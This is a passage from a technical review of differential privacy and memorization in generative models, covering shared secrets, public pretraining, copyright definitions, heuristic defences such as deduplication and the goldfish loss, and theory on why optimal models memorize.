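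With a generative model, such inferences can be much more specific. Suppose a hospital trains a model on clinical notes with DP, and thousands of the notes show that patients who take a certain combination of drugs nearly always have HIV. The model can learn this pattern. Anyone who finds out which drugs a person takes can ask the model for the likely diagnosis, even if that person has never been to the hospital.

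*Inferential or Differential* (2012) argues that inferring a person's traits from group statistics is a real weakness of DP, and shows that it arises even with simple counts. Say 1,000 people share a woman's age, occupation and district, and 900 of them have a certain condition. Publishing each count with ε = 1 changes it by about one person on average, so the ratio of the two noisy counts stays very close to 90%, and an attacker can conclude that she probably has the condition. The same amount of noise distorts the ratio much more in a small group, where it could turn 9 out of 10 into 8 out of 11.

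Defenders of DP say the definition is meant to allow inferences that don't depend on the person's own data. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's own data caused it. A method that blocked all other inferences would also have to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer. This is a good argument about what a training algorithm can reasonably prevent, but it does not settle whether a company should build a model that guesses people's diagnoses.

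Under Opinion 05/2014, guidance on anonymization from the European Union's data protection authorities, any attribute that someone can infer about a person counts as evidence that the data relate to that person. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out that these attributes include what a smoking study reveals about smokers who were not in it. A release can satisfy DP and still allow inferences of the kind the opinion describes.

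### Secrets that several people share

Some information belongs to more than one person from the start. A genome, for example, reveals a good deal about close relatives. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that ordinary conversation is full of such information.

In their main example, Alice texts her friends about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later discusses the divorce with Charlie in a separate chat. User-level DP guarantees that the model would be almost the same if Alice's messages were missing from the data, but Bob's messages, which also reveal the divorce, would still be there. Treating each whole conversation as one record doesn't solve this, because the chat between Bob and Charlie is another record.

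Data sanitization, which removes sensitive details from text before training, also has trouble with this conversation. Software can find a Social Security number in its usual format, but it may miss the same number spelled out in words. To recognize Bob's question about custody as sensitive, it would have to connect the question to the divorce.

Brown and colleagues instead want a model to meet a social standard drawn from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. On this view, whether passing on information is acceptable depends on whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms people shared it. A crisis counsellor may tell the emergency services that a client is in danger but may not tell the client's employer. Neither DP nor sanitization accounts for these circumstances.

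A secret can remain just as sensitive when many people know it, but DP protects it less as more of them write about it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. If a developer had trained a model on their e-mails with a strict user-level ε of 0.1, the group guarantee for something 300 of them wrote about would have been ε = 30. Removing duplicates would not have helped much, since the journalists wrote about the same subject in different words. DP does not distinguish a secret in 300 people's e-mails from a general fact that appears in as many, so it allows a model to learn both.

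Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to make public. A developer could then adapt such a model to one user's private text, as long as nobody else uses the adapted model.

DP still protects many shared secrets, including one that its critics cite in their own paper. An Enron employee e-mailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She wrote none of the messages, so a guarantee about the data she contributed would not cover her. Suppose the number appears in three employees' e-mails and the user-level ε is 2. The guarantee for those three employees as a group is then ε = 6. If all nine-digit numbers are equally likely, an attacker with one guess has at most a 1 in 2 million chance of extracting it. This bound holds regardless of whose number it is or whether the developer recognizes it as sensitive.

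Contextual integrity, by contrast, has no training algorithm or way to measure compliance. Even the recommendation to use only text meant for the public requires determining what each writer intended, which Brown and colleagues admit is difficult. They also accept that training with DP is better for users than training without it, and that the formal guarantee holds however the records are related.

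This reply works for long secrets in small groups. It is much weaker for Alice, because a divorce is easy to guess, and it fails for the 300 journalists. To protect them, the developer would need to keep the e-mails out of the training data.

### Pretraining data outside the guarantee

Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge collection of web text or images and then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Many projects apply DP only to the fine-tuning. The proof then takes the pretrained weights as fixed, so the guarantee does not cover the data used to train them.

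In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. types the beginning of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully answer that its guarantee held, because the number came from the pretraining data. The company is fictional, but Peter W. is real, and GPT-2 did learn his number from web documents.

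People whose writing can be downloaded have not necessarily agreed to its use in training. GPT-2's training data included contact details that Peter had given in a report to the government, and a transcript of an online conversation about politics whose participants probably did not know it was being recorded. Tramèr and colleagues fear that if people see "private" models repeat such material, they will also lose trust in DP where it covers all the data, as in a census.

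The main argument for public pretraining is that it greatly improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, DP training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. After pretraining on four billion web images, a model reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best models trained on ImageNet alone without DP. The pretraining used none of the privacy budget for the fine-tuning data. If a hospital's only alternatives to public pretraining were a useless private model and an accurate model without DP, its patients would probably be worse off with either.

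Tramèr and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about hospitals from these results. CIFAR-10, another common image test, has ten categories, all of which are in ImageNet. CLIP, a model pretrained on web images, scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images, which amounts to ε = 0. This shows that the "private" task was already well represented on the web. BASIC-L, another web-trained model, scored only 59.6% on a medical image test, slightly better than guessing.

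Later work is more encouraging for pretraining. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments on chest X-rays in which pretrained models fine-tuned with DP came close to the best results without DP. Those experiments did not include a model trained with DP from scratch, so they do not show how much pretraining helped.

DP limits what a finished model reveals about its training data, but it does not stop the company running the model from reading users' prompts. The largest pretrained models do not fit on a phone or laptop, so people who use them have to send their private text to a company's server.

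Even excellent accuracy on medical data would not address Peter W.'s complaint. Developers could pretrain on carefully selected text, obtain consent, or apply DP to pretraining as well. If they apply DP, the unit of protection matters again. Tramèr and colleagues consider guarantees for single sentences insufficient unless the developer first removes repeated references to the same sensitive information.

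### Why a private model can still copy

Suppose a famous poem appears in 5,000 training documents, and the model has a document-level guarantee of ε = 1. For the poem as a whole, group privacy gives ε = 5,000, which is too large to offer any practical protection. The model may recite the poem whenever a user asks for it without violating the guarantee, because deleting any one document would hardly change this behaviour.

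To prove copying under US law, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to it. DP instead limits how much one record can influence the result of training. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that this difference makes DP both too strict and too lenient as a test for infringement.

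Differential privacy is too strict as a standard for copyright because it limits the influence of material that anyone may use, such as ideas, facts and books whose copyright has expired. One court allowed CBS to draw heavily on an author's theories about the gangster John Dillinger because copyright did not protect the facts he presented. The law also permits some uses of protected wording, including many parodies.

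DP is too weak when a work's protected expression also appears in other records. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to base one illustration on her portrait of the singer Prince, but he made 16 works from the portrait. A model trained on Warhol's series could reproduce what was original in her photograph even if the photograph was not in the training data. If each image is one record, DP gives her expression only the weaker protection it gives a group of 16 records.

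#### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a definition meant specifically for copyright. For each copyrighted work C, the developer names a "safe" model, trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free (k-NAF) if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

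If the safe model produces something substantially similar to C with probability 10⁻¹², a model with k = 10 does so with probability at most about 10⁻⁹.

Unlike DP, this condition applies only to a model's outputs. The weights could contain the entire training set, as long as the model does not reproduce it. The developer also does not need to add noise. In one method from Vyas and colleagues, the developer divides the data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each model outputs a poem from its own half 50% of the time and never outputs the other's poem, and the two models otherwise behave identically. The lower probability is zero for both poems, so the combined model never outputs either.

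Near access-freeness (NAF) protects a work only if it appears in few enough records for the developer to separate them, so, like DP, it has difficulty with a poem that appears in 5,000 documents. The NAF limit, k, also applies to only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) constructs models that satisfy the limit for any k above zero but let a user rebuild the whole training set over many queries.

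Rescaling can also undo the protection. Suppose a training algorithm stores every book and outputs it whenever a prompt describes the book's ideas. Given such a prompt, the model trained on the half with the book gives it probability 1, and the other model gives it some tiny positive probability. For every other output, the lower of the two probabilities is zero, so after rescaling the combined model produces the book with certainty. The theorem still holds because k depends on the prompt in this method and is very large here. The example shows that the definition alone does not rule out verbatim copying, though no normal training algorithm works this way and Cohen accepts that NAF may be useful in practice.

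#### When DP does protect against copying

Cohen also proved that DP can limit copying if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. This condition is strict, since a golden dataset may contain the cover of the album *Abbey Road* or a parody of the cover, but not both.

The theorem compares a person using the real model with the same person using a model trained without anything derived from the work. Let β be an upper limit on the chance that this person would copy a work missing from the training data. If the data contain material from N copyrighted works and δ is negligible, the chance of copying with the real model is at most

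(e^ε × N + 1) × β

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, someone who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the bound is barely useful at this scale. The bound is probably too pessimistic, because it adds up the risk from every work, including works unrelated to what the user is making.

Cohen thinks it is feasible, though expensive, to build a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough for fine-tuning. Cohen calls the task hopeless for pretraining. Someone must identify not only exact duplicates but also parodies, adaptations and long quotations. Cohen agrees with Elkin-Koren and colleagues that no such formula can replace copyright law, and aims only for conditions strict enough to prevent infringement.

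Courts disagree about whether a generative model can itself contain a copy of a copyrighted work. In November 2025, a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). If weights can be an infringing copy, a guarantee such as NAF, which restricts only outputs, may not be enough. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract. A developer would then need evidence of how easily users can extract particular works, which a bound on the influence of single records does not provide.

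## How common memorization defences work and why they carry no guarantee

A developer who needs evidence that users cannot easily extract particular works can measure extraction directly. Heuristic defences aim to reduce measured extraction by acting on the training data, the training procedure, the finished model or its output. Many work well in the cases their designers tested, and a few come with theorems, but none of those theorems limits how much one record can change the model's behaviour, as DP requires.

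### Cleaning the training data

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is now standard practice, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) showed the need for it in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, where they found a 61-word sentence that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text.

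They built one tool for exact copies and another for near-copies. The exact tool joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts every ending of that sequence alphabetically. Endings that begin with the same passage then sit next to each other, so one pass through the list finds every repeat. When two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, the tool deletes the passage from one of them.

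The second tool, MinHash, looks for documents that differ only in details such as names and dates. It compares their 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words or tokens. If s is the number of 5-grams two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either, the tool flags the pair with probability

1 − (1 − s^20)^450

It flags 99.5% of pairs with s = 0.8 but only 30% of pairs with s = 0.7. A slower comparison then confirms or rejects each flagged pair.

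Before deduplication, more than 1% of the tokens that a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated without a prompt were part of passages copied from its training data. Deduplicating the data cut this share tenfold without making the model worse at predicting text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) explained the size of this effect by showing that a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

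Other measurements show smaller gains. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), deduplication cut the share of sequences that a model memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% among those with fewer than 35 copies before deduplication. It did not help with sequences that had more than about 100 copies, probably because it had missed some of the copies. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that deduplication lowered memorization only slightly in the Pythia models, perhaps because they went through the smaller dataset one and a half times. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) still drew 20,000 memorized sequences from each of two deduplicated Pythia models.

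Deduplication is difficult partly because someone must decide what counts as a duplicate. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, 10% of sequences with 32 exact copies also had more than 32 near-copies. *Merlin* (2026) cites an estimate from the same research that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that documents with the same meaning in different words produce increasingly similar gradients as models become more capable. A dataset with no effective duplicates for a small model may therefore contain many for a large one. Large datasets also force compromises. *GneissWeb* (2025), a large web dataset, was split into parts that were deduplicated separately, so a passage that occurs in two parts stays in both.

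Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each duplicated text in the training data. If the model were trained with differential privacy (DP), removing the other copies would strengthen the guarantee for the content they share, but ordinary training provides no DP guarantee.

Developers also delete or mask personal information in training data. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) compares deleting examples with repeated e-mail addresses to a masking method that reduces repetition without shrinking the dataset. Proving that this kind of defence protects privacy would require software that recognizes every form a secret can take, and a limit on what the remaining text reveals. The limit is needed because one person's exposure can depend on what other records contain, as *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) shows. During continued fine-tuning, models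 came to memorize 177 e-mail addresses that had no exact duplicates in the data. When the researchers removed other text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and trained again, the models no longer memorized 167 of them.

### Changing the training procedure

Language models normally learn to predict every token of a passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which excludes one token in k, on average, from the training loss. The model still reads the excluded tokens as context but isn't trained to produce them. When it later continues the passage, it has to predict them from what it learned from other text, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the continuation diverge from the original.

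Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and predicts each skipped token correctly with probability 0.95. With k = 3, the chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly falls from 77% to 1%. For 16 tokens, it only falls from 98% to 75%, so the method protects a long passage, such as a page of a novel, far better than a short string, such as a phone number.

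Training must skip the same tokens each time a passage recurs, or the model will eventually learn them all. The choice of which tokens to skip is therefore made by applying a hash function to the preceding tokens, which always gives the same random-looking number for the same text. In a severe test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4.

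Later work tested the goldfish loss at larger scale. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) measured copying with Rouge-L, which scores how much of the original text appears in the output in the same order, with 1 for a complete copy. After 128 exposures, most test passages scored above 0.95 with ordinary training and below 0.4 with the goldfish loss, although the loss skipped only 2% of tokens. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights, then used the goldfish loss for full pretraining. Book passages that appeared 128 times in the training data scored about 0.18, the same as passages that never appeared in it.

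Only 22 of the 10,672 test passages scored 0.7 or more, all from frequently reprinted works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. Editions of these works differ in line breaks and spacing, which changes the tokens before a word and therefore the output of the hash. The model can then learn from one edition what the loss skipped in another. Even a perfectly consistent hash would not provide DP, because it chooses which tokens to skip without regard to how sensitive they are, and nothing limits the gradient from the tokens that remain.

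Regularization methods discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. In the fine-tuning experiments of *TRAP*, most such methods changed the model's accuracy more than its memorization. Early stopping, which ends training once the loss on held-out data stops improving, removed much of the memorization but worked worst for rare secrets. In one experiment, 1% of the training examples had a random number as the answer, which the model could only memorize. The held-out loss kept improving for several more passes because of the other 99%, and the model memorized the random numbers in the meantime.

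*TRAP* therefore proposes penalizing individual tokens. The developer splits the data in half, trains a reference model on one half, and trains the main model on the other. The main model's training penalizes any token whose log-probability under the main model exceeds its log-probability under the reference model by more than a threshold c. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorization close to that of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy. If every token in a passage of L tokens stays within the threshold, the main model assigns the passage at most e^(Lc) times the probability that the reference model assigns it.

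This closely resembles the DP inequality, but the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The penalty also applies to a passage only in its original context, while an attacker may use any prompt. The reference model was trained on its own half of the records without clipping or noise, so those records can influence the main model through the penalty.

Image generators allow a different change to training. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. In rectified flow, a related method used in Stable Diffusion 3, the network trains on mixtures

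x_t = t × x_1 + (1 − t) × x_0

where x_1 is a training image, x_0 is random noise and t lies between 0 and 1. From each mixture, the network predicts the direction from the noise to the image, x_1 − x_0.

Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found that membership attacks work best near t = 0.5. For normalized data, the covariance between the mixture of noise and image and the correct direction is proportional to 2t − 1, which is zero at the midpoint. A linear prediction is useless there, and they argue that the network instead memorizes details of particular images. Training normally draws t uniformly, but they used a U-shaped distribution whose density, at its strongest setting, is 0.55 times the uniform value at the midpoint and 2.07 times at the ends. Memorization then grew more slowly on three sets of small images, while image quality stayed the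 same or improved.

The researchers measured memorization with their own membership attack, so a stronger attack could give a different result. Slower memorization also doesn't cap how much the model eventually memorizes, because every image still contributes near the midpoint and more training gives it more chances to do so. The procedure uses plenty of random noise, but the amount is not calculated from how far one image can move the weights.

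### Editing the finished model

Unlearning tries to make a trained model forget chosen material without retraining it from scratch. The developer must know which passages to remove. Hans and colleagues consider unlearning suitable for final touch-ups but prefer to prevent memorization. To prove that unlearning worked, a developer would have to show that the edited model has nearly the same distribution as one trained without the material. Testing that the model no longer recites a passage does not establish this.

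Other methods look for the parts of a network involved in copying. In a text-to-image model, cross-attention heads are small components that carry information from the prompt into the image. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared how each head behaves with and without the prompt, using 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images. A few heads in the early layers reacted unusually strongly to these prompts.

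Lian and colleagues' method selects the three most reactive heads in each of the first four layers. It takes the difference between a head's activity with and without the prompt, then removes the part of the activity that points in the direction of that difference. The average similarity between outputs and training images fell from 0.51 to 0.16, but the images also matched their prompts less well, with the usual score falling from 0.30 to 0.26. When the method was applied to all 16 layers, similarity fell to 0.07 and the prompt-match score to 0.17.

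An earlier method, NeMo, switches off individual neurons instead, but it needs several test runs for each memorized prompt. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* applies the idea to language models and removes attention heads permanently. It measures success by greedy completion, which can miss passages that sampling would reproduce.

These experiments provide good evidence that certain components contribute to known cases of copying. DP would require bounding each record's influence on the edited model, including records for which nobody has found a revealing prompt.

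### Intervening during generation

Memorization-free decoding checks a model's output without changing the model. Hans and colleagues trace the idea to a 2022 proposal by Ippolito and colleagues. Before deployment, the developer stores every run of n tokens from the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an exact match but sometimes reports a false one. If the model's next token would complete a stored run, the system blocks it and the model generates a different one.

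An output filter can guarantee that no output contains n consecutive tokens from the training data. But with n = 10, a copy that changes every tenth token can pass, and so can any secret shorter than ten tokens. A smaller n would block ordinary phrases. The filter also depends on every training record, so its refusals can reveal what the data contained.

For image models, most methods adjust the influence of the prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. This difference tends to be unusually large for prompts that lead to memorized images. Prompt-embedding adjustment shrinks the difference by changing the numbers that encode the prompt. Attention rescaling changes how strongly the model attends to particular tokens in the prompt. Lian and colleagues timed both on 500 samples. Prompt-embedding adjustment took 1,490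 seconds and attention rescaling took 1,090, compared with 1,115 for their own method.

In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead track the size of each step from noise to image. They run about 50 ordinary prompts to find the normal range for each step, for example the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. When a later generation leaves this range, the system pulls it back within the range. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this eliminated memorized images and added about 0.01 seconds per image.

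Huang and colleagues also prove that ordinary prompts stay within the normal range with high probability, so false alarms are unlikely. But an image could influence the output without pushing any step outside the range, and the theorem does not limit that influence.

### Why these methods do not imply differential privacy

An evaluation of a heuristic defence usually covers one dataset, a few trained models and a chosen list of records. If a defence prevents copying on all 500 prompts in a random sample, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.6% of prompts drawn the same way. A DP guarantee also has to hold for the most exposed record and for prompts that nobody has tried.

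Suppose dataset D′ contains a million documents with no repeated passages. Dataset D contains the same documents and one more, which states that Mara's door code is 4071. No other document mentions Mara. Deduplication changes neither dataset.

Now suppose that the training algorithm simply stores every document. When a user asks for Mara's code, the resulting model looks it up, or gives four random digits if it finds nothing. It answers "4071" with probability 1 after training on D and with probability 1 in 10,000 after training on D′. DP would require

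1 ≤ e^ε × 0.0001 + δ

With a negligible δ, ε must be at least 9.2. For a ten-digit secret, it must be at least 23, and this minimum grows with the secret's length. No finite ε holds for every dataset, even with perfect deduplication.

Deduplication does not limit how much of a particular record a neural network can memorize. In experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, models rarely produced sequences that occurred once in the training data. When they did, the best membership test still identified 10% of these sequences while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of sequences that were not in the training data.

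The other defences can also miss Mara's code. Software that removes phone numbers may not recognize a door code. If the code is a single token, the goldfish loss at k = 4 has a three in four chance of training on it normally. Unlearning helps only if someone asks for the code to be removed. An output filter that checks for runs of ten tokens won't catch a four-digit code.

DP-SGD limits and masks each record's influence by clipping its gradient and then adding noise scaled to the clipping limit. Ordinary training also has randomness, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data, but nobody has shown that it is large enough to hide the effect of any one record. A deterministic procedure cannot provide a useful DP guarantee if removing a record ever changes its result.

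Adding noise is not enough by itself to guarantee protection against memorization, as a generator of synthetic travel routes shows. *diffGHOST* (Guépin, Cisse and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator as providing a strong guarantee. The generator sorts real routes into groups of similar ones and checks whether the synthetic routes in each group lie much closer to one real route than to the next closest. If too many do, it adds random noise to that group's output and keeps the points inside a circle.

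The scale of the noise is 1% of the distance from a point to the edge of the circle. For a point 100 metres from the centre of a circle with a 500-metre radius, the scale is 4 metres. The scale depends on the circle, not on how much one person's data can change the output. Removing a person may also change whether the system adds noise to the group at all. Guépin and colleagues aim for a form of k-anonymity, in which each person's route resembles at least k − 1 others. This is a different property from DP.

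A defended model may leak very little even without a proof, but the developer has only the tests as evidence for this.

### The case for heuristic defences

Supporters can point out that these methods target the most common kind of leak. Repeated text accounts for much of what models reproduce, and deduplication removes most of the repetition. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the number of exact and near duplicates strongly predicted memorization in datasets with many repeats. On two of these datasets, duplicate counts and features of the text predicted memorization in two models better than the models' losses and gradients did.

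The methods also have few practical drawbacks. Deduplication shrank the datasets that Lee and colleagues studied by up to 19%, which saves computing time. At k = 4, the goldfish loss needs about a third more text to give the model the same number of training tokens, but Hans and colleagues found little difference in benchmark scores. In the *TRAP* experiments, by contrast, DP training reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only when it also removed most of the gains from fine-tuning. Without the empirical methods, a hospital or company that cannot accept that loss may release a model with no defence.

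A heuristic can do better than DP for text that appears in many records. Group privacy weakens the DP guarantee with every copy, while the goldfish loss skips the same tokens each time. Hans and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage, and their test with 100 repetitions supports it. A news publisher worried that popular articles will be copied therefore has good reason to want such a defence.

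Mara has less reason to rely on an empirical defence, because her code is short and appears only once. Deduplication would not remove it, and a test of long passages would not reveal the leak. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that several studies found memorization even in data with little or no duplication. Document-level DP with a small ε would protect a random code like hers, whether or not the developer knew it was in the data.

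## Why an optimal fit memorizes, and what is known about optimal private learning

A developer might want to show that a defence gives the best possible balance of quality and privacy, not just a low score on a leakage test. "Optimal" can describe either a model that fits its training objective as closely as possible or a method that achieves the best possible quality at a given level of leakage. A diffusion model that is optimal in the first sense copies its training data. Proofs about the best balance of quality and leakage cover simplified problems and algorithms built for DP, not the heuristic defences.

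### The best fit to a finite training set

A developer trains a diffusion model by adding Gaussian noise to a training image and having the network predict the original. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the original. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and x_1, …, x_n the training images, each written as a list of numbers.

A noisy image x could have come from any training image, but a nearby one is more likely. If all of them are equally common, the probability that x came from x_i is

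w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2s²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − x_j‖² / 2s²)

A model that predicts D has an expected squared error of Σ w_i ‖D − x_i‖² at this point. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ w_i (D − x_i) = 0. The weights add up to 1, so

D(x, s) = Σ w_i x_i

This function is the empirical denoiser, and *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) derives it in full. The best possible prediction is a weighted average of the training images. Many papers work with the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, which points towards more probable data. For noisy training data the score equals (D(x, s) − x)/s², so learning one amounts to learning the other.

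Suppose the training set consists of two points on a line, −1 and 1. The formula then simplifies to D = tanh(x/s²). In a simple version of sampling, the point moves halfway to the current prediction each time the noise level halves, and all the way when the noise level drops to zero. Starting from 0.6, this gives:

| Noise level s | Position x | Prediction D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.149 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.358 |
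| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.899 |
| 0.25 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | |

At high noise the two training points have similar weights, so the prediction lies near their average, but at low noise the nearer point has almost all the weight. With finer steps, practically every starting point ends at −1 or 1, even if the data came from a source that produces every number between them. *Generalization through variance* (2025) therefore predicts that a flexible enough diffusion model will reproduce its training examples if it trains on enough noisy samples of them.

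Language models have a similar optimum. If a context occurs only once in the training data, the loss is lowest when the model gives probability 1 to the token that followed it.

Real networks produce new images because they fall short of this optimum. In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) compared a trained network with the empirical denoiser on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They measured the cosine between the directions in which the two would move a noisy image, which is 1 when the directions are identical. It stayed above 0.98 for about the first 55% of generation, then fell to 0.75 at 88% and 0.39 at 98%. The two therefore differ mostly at low noise, where the empirical denoiser converges to a single training image.

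Designers can also depart from the optimum on purpose. *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (2023) uses no network. It averages the exact formula over M slightly shifted copies of the noisy input, and with small enough steps its outputs are averages of M training points. With M = 2, the example on the line can produce −1, 0 or 1. The 0 is new, but anyone who knows that it is the midpoint of two training points, and that one of them is −1, can work out that the other is 1.

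The mitigation methods of the previous section also change how a model departs from the best fit, but they come with no statement of what the result optimizes instead. Rao and Moyer's training method, for example, gives less weight to the middle noise levels. The empirical denoiser minimizes the error separately at every noise level, so reweighting the levels does not change the optimum. The method can help only because a real network does not reach that optimum. The goldfish loss does change the optimum because it excludes the skipped tokens, but it does not specify what the model should predict there.

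### When accuracy requires memorization

Less memorization can also mean less accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved this for classification problems with many rare cases. For example, a dataset of n bird photographs may contain only one of a particular species from a particular angle. Memorizing its label noticeably improves accuracy on future images if such photographs make up about 1 in n of all bird photographs, but barely helps if they are far rarer. One photograph is not enough to determine which is true, so a learner has to memorize the useless labels along with the useful ones.

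Feldman measures the cost of not doing so. Let c be the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the data. Compared with the best any algorithm could achieve,

excess error ≥ c × (expected number of single examples that the learner mislabels)

If p is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, then

c = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

which is an average of p weighted by the chance of seeing the kind exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples of 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. There c is about 0.47/n, and 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum, which is itself about 15% with ten equally common classes.

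The theorem assumes that the learner does not know the frequencies in advance and cannot predict a rare kind's label from the other examples. The version for realistic data assumes that all examples of a kind share a label and that fitting one of them improves predictions on the rest. If few kinds have a frequency near 1/n, not fitting the rare examples adds negligible error.

One objection is that, in experiments, some regularization methods made networks much worse at memorizing random labels without hurting their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks were still memorizing, because they fit the real training labels almost perfectly while their accuracy on new images was at most 78%. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing the examples whose labels a model had memorized significantly reduced its accuracy.

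Feldman defines memorization, like counterfactual memorization, by comparing models trained with and without an example, so DP limits it. Suppose a single example has one of ten equally likely labels and the other data give no clue. A learner with pure DP fits that label with probability at most e^ε × 0.1, by the argument used for the PIN. At ε = 1 this is 27%, and the learner's error in the Zipf example must be at least 5.8 percentage points above the minimum. This lower bound on the excess error falls to 2.1 points at ε = 2 and practically zero at ε = 8.

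*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun et al., 2020) extended the argument from labels to whole examples, which are often more sensitive. In one of its tasks, each example is a string of d bits from one of many groups. Each group fixes the bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. The learner has to name the group of a new string. With only one example from a group, it cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones. Any learner close enough to the minimum error must therefore store a constant fraction of all nd bits in a dataset of n examples, including many random bits that are irrelevant to the task.

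In another task, which resembles language modelling, each source has its own random string. A training example shows the string up to a random point, and the learner must predict the next bit after some other point. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the learner has one example, which is about 500 bits long on average. If the learner's error is within 1 percentage point of the minimum, its model must hold at least 430 bits of information about that example.

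These results describe the information a model contains, but they do not show that an attacker can extract it efficiently. Brown and colleagues tested extraction by querying classifiers trained on artificial data from the group-naming task. On average, they recovered more than 97% of the bits in examples that were alone in their group.

More data can reduce the need to memorize. With 1,000 examples from 1,000 equally common groups, about 370 would be alone in their group. With 20,000 examples from the same groups, almost certainly none would be. The proofs also assume that the groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the results apply to typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data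 Processing Inequalities* (2025) again finds memorization necessary in problems with long strings of bits, when the learner has a single relevant example.

For privacy, the theorems' most important assumption is that the learner cannot separate useful details from irrelevant ones, although a developer often can. Writing fluent English does not require a particular person's door code, and the theorems do not imply that masking it would make a language model worse. They are more worrying for a hospital with one patient who has a rare disease, because any detail in that patient's record might matter for the next case.

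### A proved optimum for private diffusion models

Proving that a private method is optimal requires an upper bound on its error and a matching proof that no other method with the same privacy guarantee can do better. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Hung and colleagues, November 2026) provides both results for estimating the score.

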